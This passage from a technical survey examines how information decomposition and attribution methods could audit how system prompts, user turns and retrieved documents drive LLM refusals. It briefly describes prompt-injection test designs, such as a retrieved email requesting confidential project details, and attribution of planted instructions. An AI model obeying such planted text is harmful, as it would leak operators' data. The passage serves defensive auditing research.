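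In the third example, the system admits high-scoring applicants of one gender and low-scoring applicants of the other. Both genders have the same admission rate, so there is no disparity to decompose, and a redundancy-based analysis detects no discrimination. Intervening on gender while holding ability constant reveals it, because the decision then depends entirely on gender.

PID can detect this discrimination from the same records if the auditor changes the target. Dutta and colleagues use gender as the target and the decision as one of the sources. If the decision is the target and gender and ability are the sources, the system is the same as the cooking and coding chatbot, and PID gives 1 bit of synergy.

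## Applying the method to system prompts, user turns and retrieved text

As of 6 December 2026, no published study appears to apply PID to a system prompt, a user turn and retrieved text together. Several studies decompose information from other sources, and the closest is the work on images and questions in the last section. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) applies BROJA to people who answered a question alone and then again with an AI. The sources are the person's answer and the AI's answer, and the target is the final answer. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses mutual information and interaction information to compare search methods rather than parts of a prompt.

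Other studies examine system prompts, user turns or retrieved text but don't decompose information. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) matches each sentence of an agent's output to the system prompt, the user prompt or web text by embedding similarity. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) sends conflicting instructions through the system prompt, the user turn, a tool result and a saved note, and records which one the model follows. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) varies the parts of a harmful request and records whether the model fetches a web page. An auditor could build a full study mostly from methods these papers have already tried.

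### A study design

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a scenario that would suit such a study. The system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, the user sends a message, and the model reads an email through a tool. An auditor could write two versions of each part:

| Prompt part | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Allows sharing project details with outsiders | Forbids it |
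| User turn | Asks for a summary of the latest email | Asks the model to deal with the latest email |
| Retrieved text | An outsider's email about a meeting | The same email with a request for project details |

The paper points out that the same email can be data in one context and an implied instruction in another. The auditor should therefore record which version of the email the model received, rather than whether it "contained an instruction". If the email's request for details affects the model's behaviour only when the user wants the model to deal with the email, the decomposition can then show this as synergy.

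Each version of an input needs many wordings, or the study will measure the effect of one sentence. Replacing a phrase with a neutral one instead of deleting it also helps. Nawal and colleagues did this for the topic and the requested action in 147 harmful requests, and kept the web address the same. Neutralising the action changed how often the models fetched the page by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for the topic.

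A system prompt also differs from the rest of the prompt in more than its text, because it comes first, has its own role in the chat format and usually reads like a policy. Laddha and colleagues separated the effects of these features in 14 open-weight models. When one message contained two conflicting instructions, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. Putting the instructions in separate messages lowered the first instruction's share by 20 to 61 percentage points. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model, with or without step-by-step reasoning, followed a policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was at the start of the real system message than when the same text was at the start of a labelled user message.

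Information attributed uniquely to the system prompt might come from its position or label. An auditor can keep the normal layout and treat each part's text, position and label as a single input, or vary the order as well. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) takes the first approach to a passage that arrives either in a user message or as a tool's response. The role, position and tool call all change together, so the paper presents its result as a comparison of two message sequences.

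For each run, the auditor picks a version of each part at random, independently of the others. They also have to insert the email or document directly, because a real search would choose documents based on the user's question.

Existing data on conflicting instructions can't replace this step. Laddha and colleagues' refusal scenarios have two options, and the two instructions always specify different ones. Each instruction can therefore be inferred from the other, so a nonnegative decomposition would yield only redundant information, as with the copy. The study also needs runs in which the parts agree.

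#### Coding the outputs

Refusing, disclosing project details and obeying the email are separate outcomes, and a reply can combine them. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, the model wrote a refusal 34% of the time after fetching the page for a harmful request. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful response to 67%, mostly from its own knowledge. An auditor who counted every missing tool call as a refusal would have rated Mistral-7B the safest of the seven models. Coding each outcome as yes or no and decomposing it separately is simplest, and also avoids the problems with composite targets.

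Unclear replies should have their own category. If the system prompt and the user turn both affect whether a reply is clear, dropping the unclear ones makes the two correlated in the remaining data, even though the auditor drew them independently.

Even a modest rate of labelling errors can greatly reduce the measured information. Nawal and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, and it agreed with a human on 86% of 400 outputs. If a judge mislabelled 14% of outputs at random, the measured information about an evenly split outcome would fall from 1 bit to 0.42 bits. Laddha and colleagues avoided using a judge by choosing outcomes that a program can check, such as which file the model wrote to first.

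#### From replies to atoms

A model may refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, the responses to 18% to 28% of requests changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full answer. Even at temperature zero, the responses to 5% to 12% of requests changed, partly because the judge classifying them was inconsistent.

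PID requires the refusal rate under each system prompt, not just the most common label. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the time under a strict system prompt and 40% under a lenient one. The system prompt provides only 0.03 bits of information about whether the model refuses. If an auditor keeps only the most common label for each system prompt, the rates become 100% and 0%, and the system prompt appears to provide a full bit.

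Repeating each prompt shows whether a 50% refusal rate means that the model refuses every wording half the time or always refuses half of the wordings. The atoms would be the same in either case. If the model chooses from a fixed list, the auditor can read the probabilities directly, as *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* does. That study averages them over all questions to get the overall output distribution. Counting only the most likely answers would have made ties look like a preference for whichever option came first.

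With two versions of each of the three parts and a yes/no outcome, the table has 16 cells. The BROJA measure is a reasonable default. It takes two sources, so the auditor would compare each part with the other two merged. Repeating the analysis with a measure from a different family shows how far the conclusion depends on the choice of BROJA.

### One model and three test sets

The following example is constructed. A model refuses only if the system prompt forbids a subject and the user asks about it. This is the AND rule from the medical chatbot, and the model stays the same throughout. Three auditors test it with different collections of prompts. The minimum rule and BROJA give the same atoms, in bits:

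| Test set | Redundant | Unique to system prompt | Unique to user turn | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each condition holds in half of the runs, independently | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The two conditions always coincide, in half of the runs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The system prompt always forbids the subject, and half of the users ask about it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows follow from calculations in earlier sections. In the third, the system prompt never varies, so the user turn alone determines the output and contributes the whole bit.

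One auditor would report that the prompt parts mostly work in combination, another that they duplicate each other, and the third that only the user turn matters. Each would be right about their own test set, because an atom's value depends on the distribution of prompts as well as on the model. A statement such as "this model's refusals are 60% synergistic" is therefore incomplete without the distribution.

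The 0.311 bits in the first row reflect the fact that either part alone can rule out a refusal. An observer who sees a permissive system prompt knows that the model will answer, and so does one who sees an unrelated question. Neither condition alone is enough to cause a refusal, since the model needs both.

The system prompt has influence despite its zeros in the third row, since this model would never refuse without the prompt's rule. The model's weights, and any instruction that appears in every version of the system prompt, also produce the behaviour while providing zero information about it. To include them, an auditor has to vary them, for example by adding a second model and treating the choice of model as a source.

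In a fourth test set, the system prompt might never forbid the subject. The model would then always answer, so the output would have no entropy and every atom would be zero.

If the experiment covered every combination of inputs, the auditor can calculate the atoms for a different distribution without running the model again. In the example, the refusal rate is 100% when the system prompt forbids the subject and the user asks about it, and 0% for the other three combinations. Suppose the system prompt forbids the subject in 90% of real conversations, and half of users ask about it whether or not it is forbidden. Weighting the rates by these frequencies gives 0.09 bits of redundancy, 0.67 bits unique to the user turn and 0.23 bits of synergy. A published audit should therefore include the refusal rates as well as the atoms, so that a company can use its own frequencies. This works only if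 the wordings in the test resemble those in the company's conversations.

### When the system prompt is already known

A company with one system prompt may only want to know what the user turn and the retrieved text contribute under that prompt. The auditor can then fix the prompt and decompose the other two parts with any two-source measure. If there are several deployments, the auditor can repeat this for each system prompt and average the results. Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, calls this the conditional decomposition.

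The alternative is to decompose all three parts at once, discard the atoms that the system prompt provides, and regroup the rest. Information then counts as redundant if someone who knows the system prompt could learn it from either the user turn or the retrieved text. Gutknecht calls this the contextual decomposition. Both methods split the same total, but their results can be very different.

His counterexample can be restated with two chatbots that receive equal traffic and are identified by their system prompts. In the first, half of the users ask a medical question, no document contains a confidentiality notice, and the model refuses the medical questions. In the second, every user asks a medical question, half of the documents contain a notice, and the model refuses only when there is one.

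| Decomposition given the system prompt | Redundant | Unique to user turn | Unique to document | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, with nonnegative atoms | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contextual, with I-min | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The conditional result matches how the chatbots work. In each chatbot, only one part varies, and that part determines the output. The constant part can't share information with the varying one, so there is no redundancy. I-min's contextual result combines the two chatbots and shows redundancy that neither has.

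Other measures share this problem with I-min. Gutknecht proves that with three or more sources, no decomposition without negative atoms can make the two approaches always agree. Shared exclusions and Finn and Lizier's measure do make them agree, but both allow negative atoms. A company that knows its system prompt can answer the question more easily and directly with separate two-source analyses.

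### Experiments and conversation logs

An auditor may prefer to decompose real conversations, since companies already have large numbers of them. But the system prompts, user turns and retrieved text in those conversations are correlated, because companies write rules about subjects their users tend to raise and search software selects documents that match the question.

Suppose a model ignores its system prompt and refuses all medical questions but nothing else. Half of the companies using it forbid medical advice in their system prompts. Their users ask for it in 80% of conversations, compared with 20% at the other companies. In the logs, the system prompt provides 0.28 bits of information about refusal because it predicts what users will ask. Any nonnegative decomposition would count those 0.28 bits as redundant and the remaining 0.72 bits as unique to the user turn. If system prompts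 and questions were paired at random, the system prompt would provide no information about refusal, and the full 1 bit would be unique to the user turn.

Randomly assigning system prompts rules out other explanations for the difference in refusal rates between them. We can therefore conclude that changing the system prompt in this way changes how often the model refuses, for user turns and documents drawn from this set. The experiment does not show which computations inside the model produce the change.

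Logs of language models have an advantage over most observational data, because the model's output depends only on the complete input and chance, and the log can contain the complete input. The auditor's categories may still leave out something important. For instance, users of a legal chatbot may phrase a medical question differently from users of a health chatbot, and the phrasing may affect whether the model refuses. The auditor can check for this by swapping system prompts between logged inputs and rerunning the model.

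### Decomposing effects instead of information

Some researchers want the decomposition itself to be causal. Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, split the mutual information between observed variables and a future outcome into parts they call causal. *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) breaks such contributions down by the variables' individual states. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, objects that observed data alone can't establish causation, and decomposes the effects of interventions instead.

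Jansma starts from the largest change in the average outcome that someone can produce by setting a source X:

E(X) = max over x and x′ of { E[Y | do(X = x)] − E[Y | do(X = x′)] }.

Here do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x rather than observing that value. The redundant effect of two sources is the smaller of their values of E. The unique and synergistic effects follow by subtraction, as with the minimum rule. If Y is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, these effects are changes in the probability of refusal rather than quantities in bits.

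For the constructed model with independent conditions, forbidding the subject raises the refusal rate from 0% to 50%, because half of the users ask about it. Changing the user's question from an unrelated subject to the forbidden one has the same effect. Changing both raises the rate from 0% to 100%. The redundant effect is therefore 0.5, the unique effects are zero, and the synergistic effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The same calculation gives the other rows:

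| Test set | Redundant | Unique to system prompt | Unique to user turn | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent conditions | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditions always coincide | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| System prompt always forbids | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| System prompt never forbids | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two rows are now the same, because setting one part breaks its link with the other. In the last two rows, the system prompt has an effect even though it never varies in the test set. To calculate these effects, the auditor has to run the combinations that the test set lacks. If the auditor assigns both parts at random, P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y | X = x), so they can calculate both decompositions from one experiment.

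The effects still depend on the prompts. How much the user turn can change the output depends on how often the system prompt forbids the subject, which is why the last two rows differ. Jansma finds the same kind of shift in logic gates when the input probabilities change.

The redundant and synergistic labels are less convincing, because they share the weakness of the minimum rule. Suppose a strict system prompt adds 50 percentage points to a model's refusal rate and a sensitive question adds another 50, each regardless of the other. Although these effects are purely additive, Jansma's formula gives a redundant effect of 0.5 and a synergistic effect of 0.5, with nothing unique to either part. Jansma acknowledges that this definition of redundancy is deliberately simple and that others could replace it.

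The paper includes a small test on a language model, a version of DistilBERT that scores how positive a sentence is. Jansma added words to 25 incomplete sentences such as "this movie is" and decomposed the change in the score. "Horribly bad" had a strong negative redundant effect, since each word is negative alone. "Really bad" had a negative effect unique to "bad". "Not bad" had a strong positive synergistic effect and some negative redundancy. These results match the meanings of the phrases, but the model only scores text, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on refusals.

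### Explaining a single response

After an incident, investigators usually want to know why the model gave one particular response, such as refusing a user or disclosing a document. They can't learn this from an average over thousands of prompts, because a refusal could be mostly due to the system prompt even if the user turn matters more in general.

A pointwise decomposition gives amounts for a single run. Suppose the constructed model refuses when the system prompt forbids a subject and the user asks about it. If the two conditions are independent, the model refuses in a quarter of runs, so knowing both parts raises the probability of refusal from 1/4 to 1, which is 2 bits. Knowing either part alone raises it to 1/2, which is 1 bit. Under shared exclusions, knowing only that at least one of the two conditions holds raises it to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The other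 atoms follow by subtraction.

| Test set containing this refusal | Redundant | Unique to system prompt | Unique to user turn | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent conditions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Conditions always coincide | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System prompt always forbids | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prompt, the reply and the model are identical in all three rows. An auditor using a pointwise decomposition therefore still has to choose a distribution, because the decomposition compares what happened with what usually happens. The choice of measure matters too. Finn and Lizier's measure gives this refusal 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information in the first test set.

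An input's contribution can also be negative in a single run. If the system prompt forbids the subject but the user asks about something else, the model answers. The system prompt alone lowers the probability of an answer from 3/4 to 1/2, so its total contribution is −0.585 bits. The user turn alone raises that probability from 3/4 to 1, so it contributes 0.415 bits. In an incident report, a negative figure would mean that this part of the prompt made the model's behaviour less likely.

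If the system prompt is fixed, the auditor can condition every probability on it. Similarly, one version of Zawar and colleagues' method for image prompts conditions two words' contributions on the rest of the prompt. Gutknecht shows that for shared exclusions and for Finn and Lizier's measure, this conditioning is consistent with the full decomposition in every run. The redundancy between (system prompt and user turn) and (system prompt and document) equals the system prompt's pointwise information plus the redundancy between the user turn and the document given that system prompt.

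One prompt with many sampled replies is a case between the population and the single response. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much added context reduces the uncertainty of the model's output for a single query. In its tests on mathematics problems, relevant lessons from earlier attempts reduced uncertainty more than random lessons did. The paper treats an increase in uncertainty as a sign that the context may be misleading or noisy.

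That interpretation works better for mathematics than for refusals. If a new safety rule changes a model from always answering a question to refusing it half the time, the uncertainty rises from 0 to 1 bit and the measure is −1 bit. If the rule makes the model refuse every time, the measure is zero, even though every reply has changed. An auditor investigating one prompt would do better to compare the refusal rates with and without the rule.

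## Comparison with saliency, ablation and Shapley values

Ablation means removing or replacing an input and measuring how the output changes. Comparing refusal rates with and without a rule is a simple example. Ablation and most other methods of attributing a response to parts of a prompt can start from a single prompt and response, whereas PID needs a distribution of prompts. But ablation requires the auditor to choose how to make a part absent, for example by deleting a sentence or replacing it with a neutral one. An attribution is faithful if it correctly predicts how the output changes when the inputs change.

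### Gradients and attention

Saliency methods give each input a single importance score. Gradient scores measure how sensitive the response is to tiny changes in the input's embeddings. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this version as a baseline:

gradient score of a part = Σ ‖∂ log p(response) / ∂eₜ‖₁, summing over the part's tokens t,

where eₜ is the embedding of token t and ‖ ‖₁ adds up absolute values. Because of the absolute values, a sentence that made the response less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely. A tiny change to an embedding also rarely corresponds to any real text. Integrated gradients, a variant from 2017, averages the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one, and its scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.

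Attention scores use the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens when the model generates a new one. The simplest version averages the weights over all heads and adds them up over the tokens in each part of the input. Jain and Wallace cast doubt on such scores in 2019, when they found that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients and can often be changed without much effect on the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded that the value of attention depends on how one defines and tests an explanation, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

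Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, rescue some of this information by giving each head its own learned weight θₕ:

AT2 score of a part = Σ θₕAₕ, summing over heads h,

where Aₕ is the total attention from head h to the part. They learn the weights from 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one run. AT2 predicted the effects of ablation better than gradients or average attention did, so attention weights do contain useful information that averaging over heads obscures.

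### Leave-one-out, Shapley values and interactions

Let v(G) be the probability of a behaviour, such as refusal, when the prompt contains only the group of parts G. (Many methods use the log of the probability instead.) Leave-one-out ablation removes one part from the full prompt:

leave-one-out score of part i = v(all parts) − v(all parts except i).

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, also considers smaller groups. Imagine adding the parts to an empty prompt one at a time. The Shapley value of part i is the average change in v when part i goes in, over all possible orders. For n parts, it is

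φᵢ = Σ [|G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n!] × [v(G and i) − v(G)],

summing over every group G that does not contain i. As Dutta and colleagues note in their study of admission decisions, the Shapley values add up to the total to be shared out, which here is v(all parts) − v(no parts).

A single score per part can't show whether two parts work together. For example, the cooking assistant refuses a coding question, but the model answers if the auditor replaces either the system prompt or the question with its alternative. If the auditor replaces both, a coding assistant gets a cooking question, and the model refuses again. Each part therefore has a leave-one-out score of 1. But its Shapley value is ½(0 − 1) + ½(1 − 0) = 0, because restoring that part first stops the refusal, and restoring it second brings the refusal back.

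An interaction index measures the combined effect directly. For two parts it is

v(1 and 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(neither),

which is +2 for this refusal. With more parts, the Shapley interaction index calculates the same difference for a pair with every possible group of other parts present, and takes a weighted average. The Banzhaf index gives every group equal weight.

Calculating these values exactly requires running the model on every group, so each additional part doubles the number of runs. This is feasible for a system prompt, a user turn and one retrieved document, which make only eight groups, but impossible for a hundred retrieved sentences. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), one framework for several interaction indices stops being practical at about 20 inputs, whereas the SPEX algorithm handles around 1,000. *SPEX* (2025) uses a sparse Fourier transform, which works when only a few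 combinations of inputs have much effect.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the heavy computation in another way. It replaces the language model with a simple predictor that looks up the most similar passages in the context and takes a vote on the next token. A fast formula gives this predictor's exact Shapley values. However, these values explain the predictor, which may rely on different tokens than the language model does.

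### Regression on random ablations

ContextCite estimates the scores of many sentences from a small number of runs. It keeps or removes each sentence at random with probability ½, then measures the probability p of the original response. After repeating this, typically 32 times, it fits

log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + Σ wⱼzⱼ,

where zⱼ is 1 if sentence j is present and 0 if not. The weight wⱼ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights, so most of them become zero. This suits responses that depend on only a few sentences, and explains how 32 runs can be enough for a context of 98 sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total.

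Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression similar to ContextCite's. It gives the most weight to ablations that remove almost everything or almost nothing, whereas ContextCite weights all ablations equally. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, ContextCite found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few runs.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan et al., 2025) chooses the ablations adaptively. After each run, its method, CAMAB, updates its estimate of each sentence's weight and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then draws a plausible set of weights at random, and the next run keeps only the sentences whose drawn weights are positive. Sentences that seem important are therefore included in more of the runs.

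Pan and colleagues argue that CAMAB captures interactions between sentences despite its linear formula, because it keeps a matrix of correlations between the sentences' weights. But each update to that matrix depends only on which sentences were present in the run. The response's probability affects the matrix only by influencing which sentences the method tests next, so a correlation in the matrix is weak evidence that two sentences interact.

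The Shilpika and colleagues score is closer to PID. For each token in the prompt, they calculate

log [p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with that token unknown)].

The denominator averages over the tokens that could have appeared in that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The measure is conditional mutual information for a single case, so it combines the token's pointwise unique information with its synergy. It avoids having to choose a distribution by using the model's own, but that may differ from the distribution of prompts in deployment.

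### Two tests of faithfulness

The first common test removes the parts with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without the top k parts).

A larger drop means the method found more influential parts. Leave-one-out is guaranteed to do best for k = 1, since it measures exactly this drop, but not for larger k. If two sentences repeat the same fact and a third is irrelevant, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all three have a leave-one-out score of zero and the method can't identify which two to remove together.

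The second test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), removes parts at random. For each ablation, the predicted effect is the sum of the scores of the remaining parts. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. A value of 1 means the sums rank the ablations in the same order as the probabilities do.

Other tests can give different answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the drop after removing the top parts (comprehensiveness) from the drop after keeping only those parts (sufficiency). It also lists completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the real output and the output for a baseline. Shapley values always pass the completeness test, even when they don't predict the effect of removing a single part.

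The result also depends on how the auditor removes text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage about John and Charlie followed by a sentence about where "he" travels. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, so the ablation removes a true statement and adds a false one.

### When either instruction suffices and when both are needed

In the first of two constructed cases, the system prompt tells the model to withhold salary data, and a retrieved document also says not to share its contents. Either instruction alone is enough to make the model withhold the data. In the second, the system prompt tells the model to respect confidentiality notices, and the document contains one. The model withholds the data only if both the instruction and the notice are present.

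The examined prompt contains both instructions, and the model withholds the data. The PID rows assume a test set in which each instruction appears in half of the runs, independently of the other.

| Quantity | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each instruction | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each instruction | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction index | −1 | +1 |
| Averaged redundancy (BROJA), bits | 0.311 | 0.311 |
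| Averaged unique information of each, bits | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged synergy, bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pointwise information from each instruction, bits | 0.415 | 1 |
| Pointwise information from both together, bits | 0.415 | 2 |

Leave-one-out is misleading when either instruction alone is enough to stop the model disclosing the data, because both instructions score zero even though removing both would lead to disclosure. Shapley values credit both instructions but can't distinguish this case from one where both are needed, because they average the effect of adding an instruction first with the effect of adding it second. Only the first addition matters when either instruction is enough, and only the second matters when both are needed. The sign of the interaction index distinguishes the two cases.

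The averaged PID atoms are the same for a model that withholds the data when either instruction is present and one that withholds it only when both are. Swapping "present" with "absent" and "withholds" with "discloses" turns the first rule into the second. Each instruction is present half the time, so the swap doesn't change the distribution of inputs, and a measure that is unaffected by relabelling must give both rules the same atoms. An auditor would therefore also need to report how often the model withholds the data, which is 75% of runs under the first rule and 25% under the second.

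The pointwise values differ because they describe a single run. When either instruction suffices, the model withholds the data in three-quarters of runs. Knowing that one instruction is present raises the probability of withholding to 1, a gain of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, and knowing that the other is present adds nothing. When both instructions are needed, the values are the same as for the single refusal in the previous section.

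Shared exclusions gives the first case 0.415 bits of redundancy and nothing else, which is what an auditor would want to know. The second case has the same atoms as the earlier refusal. Its 0.415 bits of redundancy are harder to interpret, since neither instruction is enough by itself. The two cases look alike on average because the same values occur in both, but in different runs. When both instructions are needed, the first case's result of 0.415 bits of redundancy alone appears in the run where both are absent and the model discloses the data.

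The constructed cases also show a limit of the LDS. Suppose an auditor gives each instruction a score of ½ and tests all four combinations equally often. In both cases, these scores wrongly predict that removing one instruction has half the effect of removing both. The LDS is still 0.82 in each case because it measures only how well the scores rank the ablations, not how well they predict the size of each effect.

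### What PID adds to Shapley values

Shapley values can also share out information instead of probability. If v(G) is the mutual information between the parts in G and the output, then for two parts

φ₁ = U₁ + ½R + ½S, and the interaction index = S − R.

*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) derives the same relation for measures of inequality. The interaction index is therefore co-information with the opposite sign, so it has the same weakness.

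This gives PID an advantage with the shared-language and split chatbots. BROJA distinguishes them, although both have Shapley values of 1 bit per part and an interaction index of zero. An auditor with access to the model can tell them apart without PID, because replacing the system prompt can change whether the shared-language chatbot refuses but never whether the split chatbot does. The advantage matters more when only records are available, or when the output is hard to divide into separate features.

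*Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) uses game theory to construct a different decomposition with only nonnegative terms. It has counterparts of unique information and synergy but no terms for redundancy, so it is unsuitable for finding out whether two instructions duplicate each other.

### How well current methods perform

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a measure of text similarity. Attention did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so an auditor can't assume a method that works on one model will work on another.

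When instructions planted in retrieved text took over the model's response, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is the best evidence that attribution can help with a safety problem, but the case was easy in one respect because a single passage caused the behaviour.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, later compared four methods on the same kinds of data. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores cheaply, and TracLLM searches long contexts for influential passages. These are the LDS values for Llama 3 8B:

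| Method | Wikipedia questions (TyDi QA) | Multi-document questions (HotpotQA) | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

ContextCite has an advantage on the LDS, which tests predictions of random ablations, because it is fitted to random ablations. On the top-1 drop, AttriBoT did better than ContextCite with Qwen3-8B on all three datasets. AttriBoT is fast partly because it can use a smaller model in place of the real one, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller substitutes give less faithful scores.

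Pan and colleagues reached a different ranking when they limited each method to 40 runs. For multi-document questions, removing the sentence each method ranked highest lowered the log-probability by 0.52 for CAMAB, 0.48 for SHAP and 0.43 for ContextCite, compared with 0.02 for a random sentence. The comparison wasn't exact, because ContextCite's code fitted a different quantity from the average log-probability that the other two methods used. CAMAB's advantage shrank with more runs. In a smaller test on 200 questions, people had marked CAMAB's top sentence as supporting the answer in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for SHAP.

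High LDS values on these datasets don't guarantee good results for system prompts and user turns. A linear formula suits news articles because they contain many separate facts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the formula to fail when several passages contain the same information, since the response then changes only if all of them are removed. Prompts are likely to contain such duplicates because companies often repeat safety rules on purpose. An auditor can check for the problem by holding back some ablations and testing whether the scores predict their effects.

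Attribution to a model's internal features has been less successful. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared importance scores for 116 features with the effects of steering (artificially changing a feature's strength). SHAP scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of those effects, and did not reliably predict their direction.

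### When the model already knows the retrieved text

Removing a document may have no effect because the document is irrelevant or because the model learned the same facts in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues noted this ambiguity in 2024, and Trinh and colleagues designed an experiment to measure it. They fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and compared each with its original version on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts they had left out of the fine-tuning.

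Fine-tuning often changed how the four attribution methods ranked the passages. Agreement between the rankings before and after was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 for identical rankings. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about 0.3 on average, so the lowest results are close to chance. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated texts would separate the effect of the new knowledge from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

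Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could reveal which passages the model had trained on. They labelled low-scoring passages as already known, assuming that removing a known passage makes little difference. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and other thresholds did no better. But the correct labels in this test record where a passage came from, not whether the model used it, so even a perfectly faithful method would do badly if many of the passages didn't help to answer the question.

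Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has already learned the content. This requirement is reasonable for citations, but not for predicting the effects of ablation. If the model gives the same answer without the document, a score of zero is correct, but it doesn't prove that the document is irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues propose two measurements that help avoid that mistake: how much of the context's benefit remains when the model sees only the top passages, and how much disappears when those passages are removed. In the constructed cases, a single instruction scores 1 on the first measurement and 0 on the second when either instruction suffices, and 0 on the first and 1 on the second when both are needed. The two scores should be kept separate, because multiplying them and taking the square root,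 as Trinh and colleagues do, gives zero in both cases.

To find out with PID whether the document and the training duplicate each other, the auditor has to vary both. If only the document varies and the model answers correctly with and without it, the document provides no information about the answer, and the ambiguity remains. When both vary, the sources are the model version (original or fine-tuned) and the presence of the document, and the target is whether the answer is correct. If the model fails only when it has neither the training nor the document, this is the either-suffices case again.

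In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal representations to distinguish retrieved passages that were in its training data from passages that were not. They ran nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with and without a retrieved passage, and measured how the passage changed the representations. Their classifier achieved an area under the ROC curve between 0.71 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

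The comparison favours the new classifier, because only the classifier used runs both with and without the passage. The labels are also doubtful. The "unseen" passages were from Wikipedia after February 2018, years before the release of these models, so the training data could easily have included them. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise older articles. Yu and colleagues also say that their method can't establish which source the model used for a particular response. A model may have seen a passage in training and still read the answer from the prompt.

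### The missing head-to-head test

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether PID predicts the effects of changing a language model's prompt better than saliency, ablation or Shapley values. Halder and colleagues checked their PID score against human labels rather than against the effect of removing a reasoning step. Deleting "mouse" from an image prompt comes closer to such a test, but it is a single example and the output is an image.

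Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, come closest to a direct comparison. Their method, RISE, scores each part of a prompt by its conditional mutual information with the output given all the other parts, then scales the scores to add up to 1. They call each score the part's unique contribution, but it also includes synergy, so RISE doesn't distinguish a part that affects the output on its own from one that does so only in combination with others.

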